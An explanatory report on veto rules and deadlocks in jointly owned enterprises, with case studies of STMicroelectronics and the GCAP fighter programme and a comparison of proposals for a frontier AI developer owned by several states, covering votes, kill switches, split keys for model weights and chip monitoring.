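Real owners do not decide independently, because they read the same reports, face the same market and talk before they vote. *Effectiveness, Decisiveness and Success in Weighted Voting Systems* (2017) allows for this by treating some voting patterns as more likely than others. The last column of the table uses a simple version, in which all owners support the same half of proposals and each approves the rest independently with probability 0.6. Each owner still approves 80% of proposals, but nine owners now reach unanimity about half the time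 instead of 13% of the time.

When owners share views, unanimity therefore blocks fewer proposals than the independent calculation suggests. For nine owners, majority rule's advantage over unanimity falls from about 85 percentage points to about 36. If the owners always agreed, 80% of proposals would pass under any rule.

Conflicting interests have the opposite effect. Three governments competing for the same factory may each reject the sites the others like. If each rejects a different fifth of the proposals, 40% pass under unanimity and all pass under majority rule. A veto is therefore likely to cause more trouble over jobs and plants than over a threat the owners share.

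A government may also drop its objection in return for something else, so more motions pass than the voting arithmetic alone implies.

### What another veto adds

The political scientist George Tsebelis studied how hard it is to change policy under different constitutions. He used the term "veto player" for a person or body that must agree to a change (Tsebelis (1995), in *Decision Making in Political Systems*). Each additional veto player can shrink the set of changes that everyone will accept but cannot enlarge it, so adding veto players tends to make the status quo harder to change.

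Suppose Kestrel, the invented rocket-engine company, makes 100 engines a year. Northland wants 160 and Southland wants 120, and each prefers whichever number is closer to its target. Northland will accept anything between 100 and 220, since 220 is as far from its target as 100 is. Southland will accept anything between 100 and 140. If both have vetoes, they can agree only on a number between 100 and 140.

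Now a third government, Eastland, also gets a veto. If it wants 110 engines, it will accept at most 120, so the three can agree only on a number between 100 and 120. If it wants 90, they cannot agree on any change. But if it wants 140, it will accept up to 180, so its veto blocks nothing that Southland's doesn't already block. *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* (Tsebelis, 2000) uses the term "absorbed" for such a veto. An owner whose preferences lie between those of the existing owners does not make agreement harder, at least while its preferences stay there.

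The European Community is his main example of removing vetoes. Its governments usually decided by unanimity until the Single European Act, signed in the mid-1980s, brought qualified majority voting into regular use. They then passed hundreds of laws and completed the single market within about five years. This is good evidence that unanimity had held them back, although they had chosen the new rule because they wanted a single market.

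Tsebelis takes no position on whether stability is good or bad, since people will want more veto players if they like the current policy and fewer if they don't. He also warns that when the official decision-makers cannot act, judges or civil servants may make policy instead. In a jointly owned firm, managers would be the most likely to do this.

### The default decides whom a veto helps

A veto protects the default, meaning whatever happens when the owners fail to agree. The drafters of the agreement choose whether that default is for an activity to stop or to continue.

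Suppose three governments review Kestrel's engine tests every year, and each favours continuing with probability 0.8, independently of the others. If the tests need unanimous approval each year, they continue 51% of the time. If the tests stop only when all three governments vote to stop them, they continue more than 99% of the time, because all three oppose them only 0.8% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). Although both rules require a unanimous vote, a government worried about the tests should insist on the first, and one that depends on the engines should insist on the second.

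Coleman made a similar point with everyday examples, which Leech retells. Anyone in a building can raise the fire alarm, so in a group of nine, 511 of the 512 possible combinations of choices set it off. Any farmer beside a stream can pollute it, but stopping the pollution is harder because it would probably take a majority vote.

The same choice of default comes up in budgets and appointments. If last year's budget carries over until the owners agree on a new one, an owner that wants to spend less has to persuade the others. If funding stops until they agree, the owner that wants to continue has to persuade them. A chief executive with no fixed term stays until the owners agree on removal, while a fixed term forces them to agree on a renewal or a successor. Under URENCO's unanimity rule, one government can refuse a new export but cannot order a plant to close, so the rule protects existing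 plants as well as secrets.

The value of the default can also change while the owners argue. If rival companies improve their engines during a long dispute, Kestrel's old design will earn less each year. The owner that loses most from the delay will then face the most pressure to give way.

### Ways out of a deadlock

Agreements between owners often include a procedure for breaking deadlocks. Most of these procedures weaken at least one owner's veto, and small owners usually depend on their vetoes more than large ones do.

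Under the mildest procedure, the dispute goes from the company's directors to senior officials and then to ministers. Every owner keeps its veto, and ministers can offer concessions that directors cannot, such as a defence order or help in another negotiation. This wider bargaining can favour a large state, which can usually offer and threaten more. A small state may still do well if it cares much more about the issue than its partners do.

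A time limit stops an owner from delaying a decision indefinitely by not answering, but its effect depends on whether silence counts as consent or refusal. If silence counts as consent, a government must object openly and on time, which is harder for a small state that has few specialists to study a technical proposal. If silence counts as refusal, the deadline only makes the refusal come sooner.

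Arbitration lets a small owner take a dispute to a panel that should disregard the owner's size. It suits questions the contract can answer, such as what a share is worth or whether a partner has broken a promise. It is much less useful when the owners disagree about whether to build a factory, because the contract rarely sets a standard for that decision. Governments also dislike showing secret technology to outside arbitrators.

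A casting vote gives the chair a second vote in a tie. On a board with three directors from each of two governments, this would let the government that supplied the chair win every dispute between them. Rotating the chair would give each side a turn, but it would also encourage each to hold back its most disputed proposals until its turn came. An independent chair protects a small owner better, provided that owner has an equal say in choosing the chair.

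Owners can also replace unanimity with a supermajority. In the table above, nine owners with independent views pass 74% of proposals when seven votes are needed, compared with 13% under unanimity. Blocking a proposal then takes three owners, so a small owner needs two allies to do it.

If votes are unequal, a supermajority rule can leave a small owner with no influence. The six-vote rule at EADS Participations did this to the Spanish director. If the French directors voted as one bloc and the German directors as another, a motion passed whenever both blocs approved it and failed whenever either refused, so the Spanish vote never changed the result.

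A buy-out clause ends a deadlock by ending the partnership. In one common version, one owner names a price per share, and the other must either sell its own shares or buy the first owner's at that price. The risk of having to sell should keep the first owner from naming too low a price, but only if the other owner has the money to buy.

Say Kestrel's shares are worth €10 million each, and Northland, which owns 40, names a price of €6 million a share. Southland can sell its 20 shares for €120 million or buy Northland's 40, which are worth €400 million, for €240 million. If Southland can't raise €240 million, it has to sell for €80 million less than its shares are worth. An independent valuation would protect Southland's money, but Southland would still lose its say over the engines, leaving one government in sole control of them.

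### STMicroelectronics: equal owners who wanted different chief executives

The French and Italian governments indirectly own 27.5% of STMicroelectronics, a chipmaker with about 50,000 employees, in equal shares. Italy and France each choose three members of its supervisory board, and the other three are independents, according to il Giornale's *Stm, Chery resterà in sella un altro anno. Focus sui conti*. By an informal agreement, the two countries take turns filling the posts of chair and vice-chair.

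In 2024 Italy opposed a new three-year term for STMicroelectronics' chief executive, Jean-Marc Chery, because it believed the company's investments favoured France, Bloomberg reported. Chery got the term anyway. Early in 2025, Italy wanted to put Marcello Sala, a senior treasury official, on the supervisory board. According to Reuters' *Italian top government official seen joining STMicroelectronics supervisory board*, the governments' holding company would name the candidate, but the supervisory board and then the shareholders also had to approve him.

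The board rejected Sala. That April, Italy's economy minister, Giancarlo Giorgetti, responded that his government's attitude would be one of "criticism and opposition" (Reuters' *Italy says it opposes the CEO of STMicro* (2025)). Italy wanted France to help replace Chery, but France stood by him. The company then rejected another Italian attempt to get Sala appointed (Reuters' *STMicro rejects call to let shareholders vote on Italian board candidate* (2025)).

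Italy's parity with France was not enough to get its candidate onto the board. Under a simple majority, the three members chosen by France and the three independents could outvote Italy's three. If approval needed seven of the nine votes, France's three could block it alone. Removing Chery would have been at least as hard, because his term ran to 2027 and he would stay unless enough directors agreed to replace him.

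The directors chosen by Italy did not always vote as the Italian government might have wished. On 10 April 2025 the supervisory board unanimously approved details of a plan to reshape the company's factories, and in the same statement renewed its support for Chery (STMicroelectronics (2025)). Italian media expected the resulting job cuts to fall more heavily on Italy, with 1,500 losses at two Italian plants and 1,000 in France, according to All About Industries' *ST Microelectronics Withdraws Layoff Plans in Italy*.

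The two governments settled by trading concessions on several issues. In September 2025 the company promised to cut jobs in Italy only through voluntary departures. The next month it announced two new Italian board members, the diplomat Armando Varricchio and Orio Bellezza, a former company executive. CNA's *STMicro names new Italian board members, defusing tension with Rome* also cited a source who expected a recruitment firm to start screening possible successors to Chery. In May 2026 Varricchio became chair for three years, replacing Nicolas Dufourcq of the French state investment bank Bpifrance, who became vice-chair (Boursorama's *Armando Varricchio devient président du conseil de surveillance de STMicro*).

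In October 2026 the supervisory board, now with an Italian chair, proposed extending Chery's term by a year, according to Teleborsa's *STM proporrà il rinnovo del mandato di Jean-Marc Chery a Presidente* (2026). If shareholders approve in 2027, he will stay until May 2028.

Veto-player theory explains the first part of the quarrel well. Italy wanted to replace Chery as chief executive, France did not, and he kept his job. The theory explains the extension of his term less well, because Italy had a better chance to push for someone else as the term expired. Italy may have accepted the extension in return for the chair and the promise on jobs. The company's recovery may also have helped. Its revenue rose 26% in the second quarter of 2026, and it made a profit of $222 million after a loss a year earlier.

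### The fighter programme: a budget that worked as a veto

Britain, Italy and Japan are developing a combat aircraft together through the Global Combat Air Programme (GCAP). On 14 December 2023 they signed a treaty in Tokyo that created a steering committee of the three governments and an agency that works under it (Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, *Convention on the Establishment of the Global Combat Air Programme*, 2024).

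A separate company, Edgewing, designs the aircraft. BAE Systems of Britain, Leonardo of Italy and a Japanese company, JAIEC, each own 33.3% of Edgewing, according to Leonardo (2025). Like URENCO, the programme has a treaty body above a company owned in thirds. But the governments are also Edgewing's customers. Their agency negotiates the contracts and supervises the work, so they can steer the company through what they order and pay for.

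The partners spread the top posts among the three countries. Their governments send equal delegations to the steering committee and take turns chairing it. The treaty requires the agency's chief executive and directors to have different nationalities. The agency, first headed by Masami Oka of Japan, shares a British headquarters with Edgewing (Janes). Edgewing's first chair came from BAE Systems, and that post also rotates, according to DSEI Japan. Edgewing's chief executive, Marco Zoff, came from Leonardo.

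The treaty requires unanimity to admit a new member, amend the text or dissolve the organisation. It leaves the voting rules for most other decisions to a further arrangement between the governments. They must settle disputes about the treaty by consultation, with no arbitrator and no deadline. If one government is concerned about another's plan to export the aircraft, the three must promptly hold high-level talks. Only disputes over contracts with industry go to a conciliation committee and, where possible, to arbitration.

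A government that still disagrees can leave, normally on 12 months' notice after consulting the others. It must meet its commitments until it leaves, and its duties over costs and secrets continue afterwards. The right to leave gives a small partner some bargaining power, but only if the others need its money, market or technology.

The GCAP fighter programme's hardest test so far was over funding. While Britain delayed its defence spending plan, the programme relied on a £686 million stop-gap contract that ran only to 30 June 2026, and Japan pressed for a longer commitment. Britain provided the money on the day the existing funding was due to run out (Kington (2026), *UK defense plan to unlock fresh GCAP contract before Farnborough Airshow*). The three countries then awarded a £4.6 billion development contract (Kington (2026), *Multibillion-dollar contract secures ‘major step forward’ for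 GCAP fighter jet*).

The British government still wanted the aircraft and had not voted against it, but work would have stopped without new money, so Britain's late budget had nearly the same effect as a veto. At STMicroelectronics the default was that Chery stayed, which favoured France, whereas in the fighter programme work stopped by default, which put the most pressure on whichever partner needed the aircraft soonest.

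The treaty also divides the programme into phases that need separate approval, so the risk recurs. If each of the three governments independently approves each of four phases with probability 0.9, the chance that all twelve decisions are favourable is 28%. The real odds should be better, because a government that has already spent billions will be reluctant to refuse the next phase.

More partners could bring in money but might also add vetoes. In July 2026 Canada became an observer, the programme's first expansion beyond the founders (Young, Hepher and Plucinska (2026), in *New British prime minister gains early defense win*). If a fourth government joined with a veto, the power to act under unanimity would fall from one in eight to one in sixteen. If each government independently approved a motion with probability 0.8, the chance of passing it would fall from 51% to 41%. Zoff has insisted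 that Edgewing could add more industrial partners without undue delay, according to Aviation Week's *GCAP Program Faces ‘Trade-Offs’ If More Partner Nations Enter*. He may be right if the newcomers get work on the aircraft without a vote on the steering committee.

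## Proposals for an AI developer owned by several states

Since 2024, researchers have published several plans for governments to jointly own a frontier AI developer, an organisation that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Training such a model takes a huge cluster of specialised chips and produces the model weights, the numbers that make up the finished model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model. A plan therefore has to specify where the computers are located and who holds the weights, as well as how the states divide shares, votes and funding.

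The plans differ most over the role of the United States, which has most of the world's AI computing power. In some, other countries would pool their resources to compete with American companies. In others, allies would join an American-led project, and the American government would hold more power than any one government has at URENCO or Airbus.

### Airbus for AI

*Airbus for AI* (Tan, Jackson and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Public AI Company" for countries that cannot individually keep up with the United States and China. The paper names ten possible members, including Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea. Each would choose a "national entity" to take part, which could be a private company such as France's Mistral, a public laboratory such as Japan's RIKEN, or a new partnership between government and business.

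The joint company would handle pre-training, the expensive first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text and other data. It would also allocate computers and staff, and sell the models under one brand. The national entities would adapt the models to local languages and run them in local data centres. Some entities would own their adapted versions, as national airlines own the Airbus aircraft they fly, so several members would hold model weights.

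Tan and colleagues suggest a full merger, a cooperative like the early Visa card network or a loose federation, but think the form of ownership will most likely be "something bespoke". Votes and vetoes would depend on the form chosen. They recommend more firmly that the company start with four laboratories rather than twenty, leave commercial decisions to its managers, give no country a permanent quota of the work and have a plan for closing down if it fails.

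Much of the money would come from what governments already spend on national AI projects. Governments could also buy shares, promise to use the company's models in public services, or give it public data and computing time. In the proposed trial, ten people would work for three months on existing open models, using about $150,000 of computing. This could show whether the laboratories can work together, but it would reveal little about how to fund a leading model, for which the brief mentions a cost of $2 billion.

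### The Oxford blueprint

Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) make a similar case in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* on behalf of "AI bridge powers", countries with skilled researchers, data and computers, but not enough of them to stay at the frontier alone. The paper, published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative in November 2025, puts the American share of the world's AI computing power at about 75%, China's at 15% and the European Union's at 5%.

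The partners would build a few core sites, fewer than one per member state, and link them to computers elsewhere in the partnership. They might rent foreign computers at first, but should rely as little as possible on machines that outsiders own or host. In practice, the chips would still come from American firms.

Members could pay in money, computing time, data or staff. In return, they might receive equal rights to use the models, or rights that increase with their contributions. The founders would decide whether to license the models, run them centrally or publish them. They would also choose the voting rules. The blueprint calls only for quick decisions and for governments to oversee managers who have freedom to operate.

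Abecassis and colleagues project that the leading training run will cost $6.6 billion in 2028 and the computing cluster it runs on $20.6 billion. They extrapolated these figures from past trends, and the figures may well be too low. Their projection for 2026 is $1.1 billion per training run, but the paper's notes cite a forecast of $5 billion to $10 billion for that year by the head of Anthropic, an American developer.

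The blueprint's evidence on talent is also weaker than it looks. It reports that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. That count includes researchers who have already moved to American laboratories, whom the partnership would have to persuade to return.

### A European laboratory with weighted votes

Several authors have suggested a "CERN for AI", named after the physics laboratory near Geneva that European states fund together. *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025), written for the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, goes further than most by proposing a voting system. The project would begin with EU members and close partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada.

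Each member state would send one political representative to the governing board. A state's voting power would depend partly on how much it had invested, and major decisions would need a supermajority of the weighted votes. The European Commission might have an extra seat to break ties. That seat would be of little use on major decisions, because a tied vote falls short of a supermajority. The plan gives no percentages, so it is unclear whether any country could block a decision alone.

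The board would appoint the executive director, admit new members and approve large increases in scale or the release of models, but it would stay out of daily management. Petropoulos and colleagues worry that governments with a say over individual programmes would favour their own industries. The director would therefore choose the other senior managers, who could not add layers of management without the board's permission. At EADS, by contrast, the French and German shareholders had fought over appointments well below the top level.

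The project would need €30–35 billion over its first three years, mainly from the EU, member governments and private partners. It would own computers and rent out spare capacity. The preferred legal form is a Joint Undertaking, a type of body that the EU can create for research under its founding treaties.

### Intelsat: votes that followed use

The main alternative to parity is modelled on Intelsat, which was created to own and run a worldwide system of communications satellites. The United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia signed the interim agreements establishing it in August 1964. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), published by the research organisation Forethought, describes how these countries shared control and recommends the arrangement for AI. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly an AI system that can do almost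 any intellectual work as well as the most capable people.

Each country's votes in Intelsat depended on its expected use of the satellites, which the founders estimated from international telephone traffic. The United States made the most international calls. The estimate also counted domestic calls over more than 2,000 kilometres, such as those to Hawaii, which raised the US share further. The United States began with 60.1% of the votes, according to Forethought. Members also put in capital, earned a return on it and paid for the service they used.

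New Intelsat members could take up to 17% of the votes in total, and the founders' shares would shrink in proportion. Forethought states that the American share could never fall below 50.5%, but a 17% cut would reduce a starting share of 60.1% to 49.9%, so one of the figures must be slightly off. Histories of Intelsat usually put the starting share at 61%, which would leave 50.6%. The founders meant the United States to keep a majority, so that nothing could pass without its support.

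The allies were protected by a list of 14 important decisions that the United States could pass only with another 12.5% of the votes beyond its own. Canada, Japan and Australia together had only 8.5%, so the United States also needed some support from Europe. For decisions on the satellites, budget, contracts and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5% if the members had not agreed after 60 days.

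Suppose the United States had proposed a budget in 1964 that every European member opposed. With the support of Canada, Japan and Australia, it would still have been four percentage points short of the vote it needed. Sixty days later, the same votes would have been enough. Europe could have delayed the budget, but could have stopped it only by winning over one of the other three. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

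The United States also managed the system through COMSAT, a private company set up under a 1962 American law. The president appointed three of COMSAT's 15 directors, while telephone companies and public shareholders had six each. Under Intelsat's contract rules, members could expect work in proportion to their investment only if their firms matched competitors on price and quality. Airbus's partners divided the work on their aircraft without this condition.

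### How American control of Intelsat declined

The founders had secured a quick deal on American terms by promising to replace the interim agreements with permanent ones. Everyone expected the American lead in satellites to shrink, so the Europeans could hope to bargain from a stronger position later.

Negotiations began in 1969, and the permanent agreements, based on a compromise proposed by Japan and Australia, took effect in 1973. They limited the United States to 40% of the votes, however much it used the system, and transferred management from COMSAT to Intelsat by 1979. They also created an assembly in which every country had one vote, and made it easier for members to set up regional satellite systems outside Intelsat.

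Once its share of the votes in Intelsat fell to 40%, the United States needed other members' support to pass a decision. By then it had much of what it wanted. Intelsat had launched its first satellite in April 1965 and covered every inhabited continent by 1969. The American government had also secured the type of satellite it preferred, which stays above one point on the equator and works with simpler ground stations. The telephone company AT&T had planned a different system that would mainly have served rich countries.

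Intelsat became a private company in 2001, after regional satellites and undersea cables had taken much of its business. Its early years are good evidence that a dominant country will sometimes accept limits on its power in exchange for speed and allied support. They are weaker evidence about AI, because Intelsat's satellites were mainly commercial and armed forces ran their own. Forethought acknowledges that the military value of AGI would make governments less willing to share it. It also points out that the United States relies on its allies for advanced chips, whereas it did not rely on them for satellites, and that this should give the allies more bargaining power.

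### MacAskill's "Intelsat for AGI"

The philosopher William MacAskill based a detailed design on this history in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). He calls it a work in progress and expects many details to be wrong, but it is the only one of these plans with a draft treaty.

The United States would found the project with eight allies. Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand already share intelligence with the United States, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany make essential equipment or materials for the chip industry. Taiwan makes the most advanced chips, but MacAskill leaves it out of the founding group to improve the chance that China will join later. The project would hire one or more existing companies to build the AI and would own the results.

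| Holder | Share of equity | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Yes |
| The other eight founders together | 15% | Yes |
| All countries that keep to the project's rules | 10% | In proportion to equity, for members |
| Later investors, including companies | 23% | Only if they are countries |

Founders would invest in proportion to their shares. If the project raised $90 billion and gave away 10% of its shares, the United States would pay $52 billion, the other founders $15 billion and later investors $23 billion.

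The American government could decide most questions alone by simple majority. Major decisions would need two thirds of the votes. These decisions include choosing the company that builds the AI, setting limits on the values it is trained to follow, deploying a model and releasing its weights. If every share carried a vote, the United States and all eight allies would together hold 67% of the votes, just enough to pass them.

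But companies would have no votes. If they bought the whole 23% and only the remaining shares counted, the United States' 52% stake would carry 67.5% of the vote, enough to take major decisions alone as well. MacAskill's summary of the plan prevents this by also requiring the consent of two thirds of the founders, or six of the nine, so four allies together could block a major decision. The voting clause in his draft treaty omits this condition, so the allies could lose their protection if negotiators used the draft unchanged.

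MacAskill also proposes giving the allies some of their power through control of the data centres. Half the computing power would be in the United States and half in other founding countries. Leaders of every founding country would have access to "kill switches" that shut the data centres down. If any leader could use a switch alone, New Zealand would have as strong a veto over running the computers as the United States.

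If technically possible, the project would encrypt the weights and give each founder a part, and six founders, whatever the size of their shares, would have to agree before anyone could decrypt them. Read literally, this rule would let six allies unlock the weights against American wishes, while the United States would need five partners to do so.

Members would agree not to train frontier models outside the project without its approval, which would give the project a near-monopoly. Other countries that accepted the same limit would receive a share of the profits and could buy access to some models. The first treaty would be temporary, as Intelsat's was. Governments would have to replace it within five years of achieving AGI or by 2045, whichever came first.

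### An American project with allied partners

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes a partnership between the American government, its allies and leading technology companies, but gives the allies much less formal power. He considers three voting systems: consensus, one vote per country, and votes weighted by financial contribution, as at the World Bank. He expects the American government to reject all three because it might face gridlock or be outvoted. He thinks it would more likely make the decisions itself after informing or consulting its partners.

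The allies would negotiate terms before joining and could leave if they disliked the results. Their power to leave would matter because they control essential supplies, including the Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories used to make advanced chips. They could threaten to start a project of their own, but Belfield doubts that the East Asian allies would go through with it, since they rely on the United States for defence against China.

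His closest model is the F-35 fighter, which Lockheed Martin builds for the United States and a group of allies. Each ally's contribution determines how much technology it receives, which contracts its firms can bid for and how soon it gets its aircraft. For AI, governments and companies would share the cost of computing clusters, which could reach hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030. The main clusters would be in the United States, protected by its security services.

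Partners could use the trained model over a network while the weights stayed at the centre. If security were good enough, the project might instead send the weights to a licensed company or agency in each country. It would then have to check that nobody copied the weights or gave the model dangerous new abilities.

In a separate proposal for controlling chips, Belfield describes hardware that would start a large training run only after all parties approved it with cryptographic keys. Building this into the joint project would give each partner a real veto, which they would lack under his political arrangements. He rates the partnership above a purely private or national project for legitimacy and safety, but ranks it last for feasibility.

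### Shares for anyone who can buy them

In 2025, the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed "open global investment", a model in which one or more private firms would develop AGI and sell shares around the world. It would not need a jointly owned state company. Governments could buy shares alongside pension funds and private citizens, perhaps up to a limit of 20% for any one country.

Shares in the developer could carry different numbers of votes. In Bostrom's illustration, ordinary shares have one vote each, a second class has ten and founders' shares have 1,000. The shares with extra votes might be sold only to citizens of countries that had accepted rules on responsible AI. A government could therefore hold a large economic interest but have little voting power.

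The host state, probably the United States, would not need shares to influence the company, because it could regulate it, forbid a product or halt development of a new model. Bostrom wants the host to promise not to nationalise the company or impose punitive taxes on it. Placing data centres in several countries would help to enforce this promise, because other governments could seize the ones on their territory if the host broke it. The company would presumably keep the model weights.

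Bostrom argues for relying on property law because investors and courts already understand it, whereas a new international body would be untested. Wide ownership would also give powerful people in many countries a reason to defend the company. But it would not guarantee them the use of its products, because the host country could still ban exports of the best models. Bostrom accepts that rivals such as China might continue their own projects for this reason.

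### How far the Airbus and URENCO comparisons go

These authors mostly cite Airbus as an example of countries combining to challenge a dominant American industry. Tan and colleagues develop the comparison furthest, describing how governments gave Airbus money and early orders and how the partners divided the work. They also compare the aircraft industry of the 1960s with AI today. Both have a few dominant firms and very high costs of entry, but aircraft makers sold to a small number of airlines over decades, while AI companies serve hundreds of millions of people and replace their products within months.

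Their account leaves out the shareholder pacts through which France and Germany balanced their power, and it credits the division of labour with making Airbus efficient, although the same practice contributed to the A380's wiring problems. They advise against permanent national quotas, which suggests that they see the danger of dividing work among countries. In effect, they want the public support that Airbus received early on without the national bargaining that came with it.

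The other authors use Airbus more loosely. Abecassis and colleagues list it as a precedent alongside CERN and Intelsat. Belfield mentions it in a footnote on European joint projects. MacAskill's paper suggests that allies could threaten to build their own AI, an "Airbus for AGI", if the United States shuts them out.

None of these designs adopts URENCO's three equal ownership shares or its committee of governments, each with a veto. The closest parallel to URENCO's business is Belfield's comparison of the joint project to a central enrichment plant that ships reactor fuel to guarded power stations. His comparison covers what happens to the product after it leaves the plant, but not how governments would share control of the plant, which is the problem the Treaty of Almelo was written to solve.

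### Commitments and statements by governments

Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, has called for a CERN for AI. Her call is the most prominent official support that the proposals cite, but it was a political statement that did not create or fund a developer. Belfield also mentions a 2024 report that the Commission was considering €100 billion for AI research over five to seven years.

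Public AI's *An Airbus for AI* (2025), a summary of the brief by Tan and colleagues, claims the idea is "already informing discussions with policymakers". This claim comes from the proposal's supporters, and the summary names no government that has agreed to take part.

By late 2025, governments had made firmer commitments to shared computers and research. Abecassis and colleagues count more than €20 billion in EU commitments to AI infrastructure. Jupiter, a supercomputer in Germany with 24,000 AI chips, was running, and the EU planned five "gigafactories" by 2027, each with at least 100,000 chips. Britain had joined EuroHPC, the European supercomputing partnership, and Canada had contributed €99.3 million to join the EU's research programme, according to Petropoulos and colleagues.

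The EU has also funded groups of laboratories, including OpenEuroLLM and TrustLLM, to train models together. These research consortia come closer to a jointly funded developer, but they have no common owner or product. Tan and colleagues doubt that they can compete, because each partner brings its own research agenda and the budget is fixed.

### The proposals compared

| Proposal | Owners | Votes | Veto | Who pays | Computers | Model weights |
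|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tan and colleagues | National companies, laboratories or partnerships | Left open | Left open | Governments and national entities | Shared for training, local for use | National entities own adapted versions |
| Abecassis and colleagues | A partnership of middle-sized powers | Founders decide | Founders decide | Members, in money or in kind | A few core sites, linked to others | Founders choose how to share models |
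| Petropoulos and colleagues | A European public body with outside partners | Partly weighted by investment | Depends on the supermajority | EU, member states and private partners | The body's own | Board approves major releases |
| MacAskill | United States 52%, other founders 15%, others 33% | By equity, for countries only | United States; four other founders together, under the summary's rule | Investors, in proportion to equity | Half in the United States, half in other founding countries | Encrypted parts held by each founder |
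| Belfield | American-led partnership of states and companies | Probably none for allies | United States | Governments and companies | United States | Kept centrally or sent to licensed bodies |
| Bostrom | Investors worldwide, including states | By class of share | Host state, through regulation | Investors | Spread over several countries where security allows | Presumably the company |

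## Applying these controls to an AI developer

In December 2026, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) in Paris, a first step towards owning an AI laboratory together. The French presidency called the launch "historic" in *L'Europe lance EFAI* (Élysée, 2026). The states will pool public computing time in a consortium, which will be the shareholder of a non-profit laboratory, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI*. Super Express' *Powstanie europejskie laboratorium AI. Polska dołącza do technologicznej szarży* gives 2027 as the planned start.

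EFAI will study subjects such as models of the physical world and new training methods, so it is not yet a frontier AI developer. Its launch statement left open how it will license its models. A jointly owned firm at the frontier would face harder problems, and the controls at URENCO and Airbus would solve only some of them.

### Giving up rival programmes

In the Treaty of Almelo, Britain, Germany and the Netherlands each gave up commercial centrifuge work outside URENCO. They could promise this because their governments controlled the patents and know-how. No government has that control over frontier AI, which several private firms, most of them American, develop with their own money. If three states other than the United States banned rival programmes among themselves, almost every leading developer could carry on as before.

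The governments behind EFAI are also supporting private companies in the same field. At the Paris summit, the French developer Mistral and the Dutch company ASML, which makes chipmaking machines, announced plans to build computing infrastructure in Europe for training advanced models. The French, Dutch and German leaders signed a joint pledge with both firms, according to CursDeGuvernare's *8 companii europene din Franța, Germania și Țările de Jos*.

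A promise by the United States would be worth far more, but the American government would have to restrain its own companies by law. Under MacAskill's draft treaty for Forethought, no member could train a model with more than 10²⁷ floating-point operations (a computer's individual arithmetic steps) without the joint project's approval. A member training such a model would also have to accept checks that the model was not learning to automate AI research.

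Any such limit would weaken with time. Enriching uranium to a given level takes as much separative work as it did in 1970, but *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) points out that AI developers need fewer operations each year to reach a given level of performance. If the number needed halved every year, a model that takes 10²⁷ operations today would take an eighth as many in three years. MacAskill would let the project adjust the threshold, so the owners would repeatedly have to agree on a new one.

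To reduce reliance on promises, Belfield suggests that chipmakers could sell the most advanced chips to the joint project first, and perhaps eventually to nobody else. This would give the countries that make chips and chipmaking equipment a large role in enforcement, whatever their stake in the developer.

### A black box for model weights

The operator of a black-box centrifuge plant feeds in gas and collects the product without seeing how the machines work. Similarly, the host of a black-box AI system would send questions to a model and receive answers, but could not read the model's weights, which would stay inside sealed hardware.

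The host would gain much more by opening this box than by opening a centrifuge. Pakistan needed years of work and a network of suppliers to use the designs that Khan took. Someone with moderate expertise and a copy of the weights could skip the expensive training and run the model with far less computing power than training requires. Sastry and colleagues see no obvious parallel in the history of nuclear proliferation.

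A host can also copy some of a model's abilities by training another model on its answers, a method called distillation. Enriched uranium, by contrast, is of little help in building a centrifuge. The owners of an AI developer would therefore need to limit how many questions the host could ask, and perhaps which ones.

The necessary hardware was far from ready when the AI policy researcher Brundage described it in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*. Chips had protected areas, but these were too small to hold a full-sized model, and data centres were either large or secure, but not both. He wants a joint project to fix this before it trains anything very powerful. He would consider it a success if nobody could remove the weights without "a highly visible series of decisions" involving many people.

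The owners could also encrypt the weights and split the key. *Privacy-Preserving Coordinated Operation of Multi-Player Industrial Network Using Secure Aggregation* (2026) describes the standard method, which dates from 1979 and hides a secret number in a random curve. Suppose the key is 7 and any two of three owners should be able to recover it. A computer picks a random line that crosses the vertical axis at 7, such as *y* = 7 + 3*x*, and gives each owner one point on it, here (1, 10), (2, 13) or (3, 16). Any two owners can draw the line through their points and find the 7. One owner alone learns nothing about the key, because lines through a single point can cross the axis at any height. To require all three owners, the computer uses a curve that takes three points to determine. Real systems use the same method with much larger numbers.

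In this simple version, the computer that picks the line knows the whole key. *HE-OFT* (2026) uses a scheme in which the parties generate their shares together and nobody holds the complete key. They can also compute on encrypted data, but each multiplication uses up part of a limited allowance, which they must all help to restore. Frontier models need so many multiplications that encrypted computation is unlikely to be practical for them soon.

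Splitting the decryption key among the owners is most useful for a finished model in storage. Ordinary chips need the decrypted weights to run a model, and during training they change the weights constantly. An owner that withholds its part of the key can keep the others from opening a stored model, but cannot recall a copy already running.

The threshold raises the same problem as any voting rule. If two of three parts are enough, two owners can unlock the model against the third's wishes. If all three are needed, one owner can permanently lock out the others, and an accident that destroys one part would permanently lock out all three.

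### Counting chips instead of uranium

Safeguards inspectors compare the uranium that enters an enrichment plant with the product and waste that leave it, and investigate if any is missing. They could not detect the theft of an AI model's weights this way, because copying the weights leaves the originals in place.

Inspectors would have to monitor the computers instead. Sastry and colleagues compare an AI chip to a centrifuge and a data centre to an enrichment plant. The chips are easier to track than many nuclear goods because very few firms can make them. But chips give off no radiation, so border guards would find smuggled ones harder to detect.

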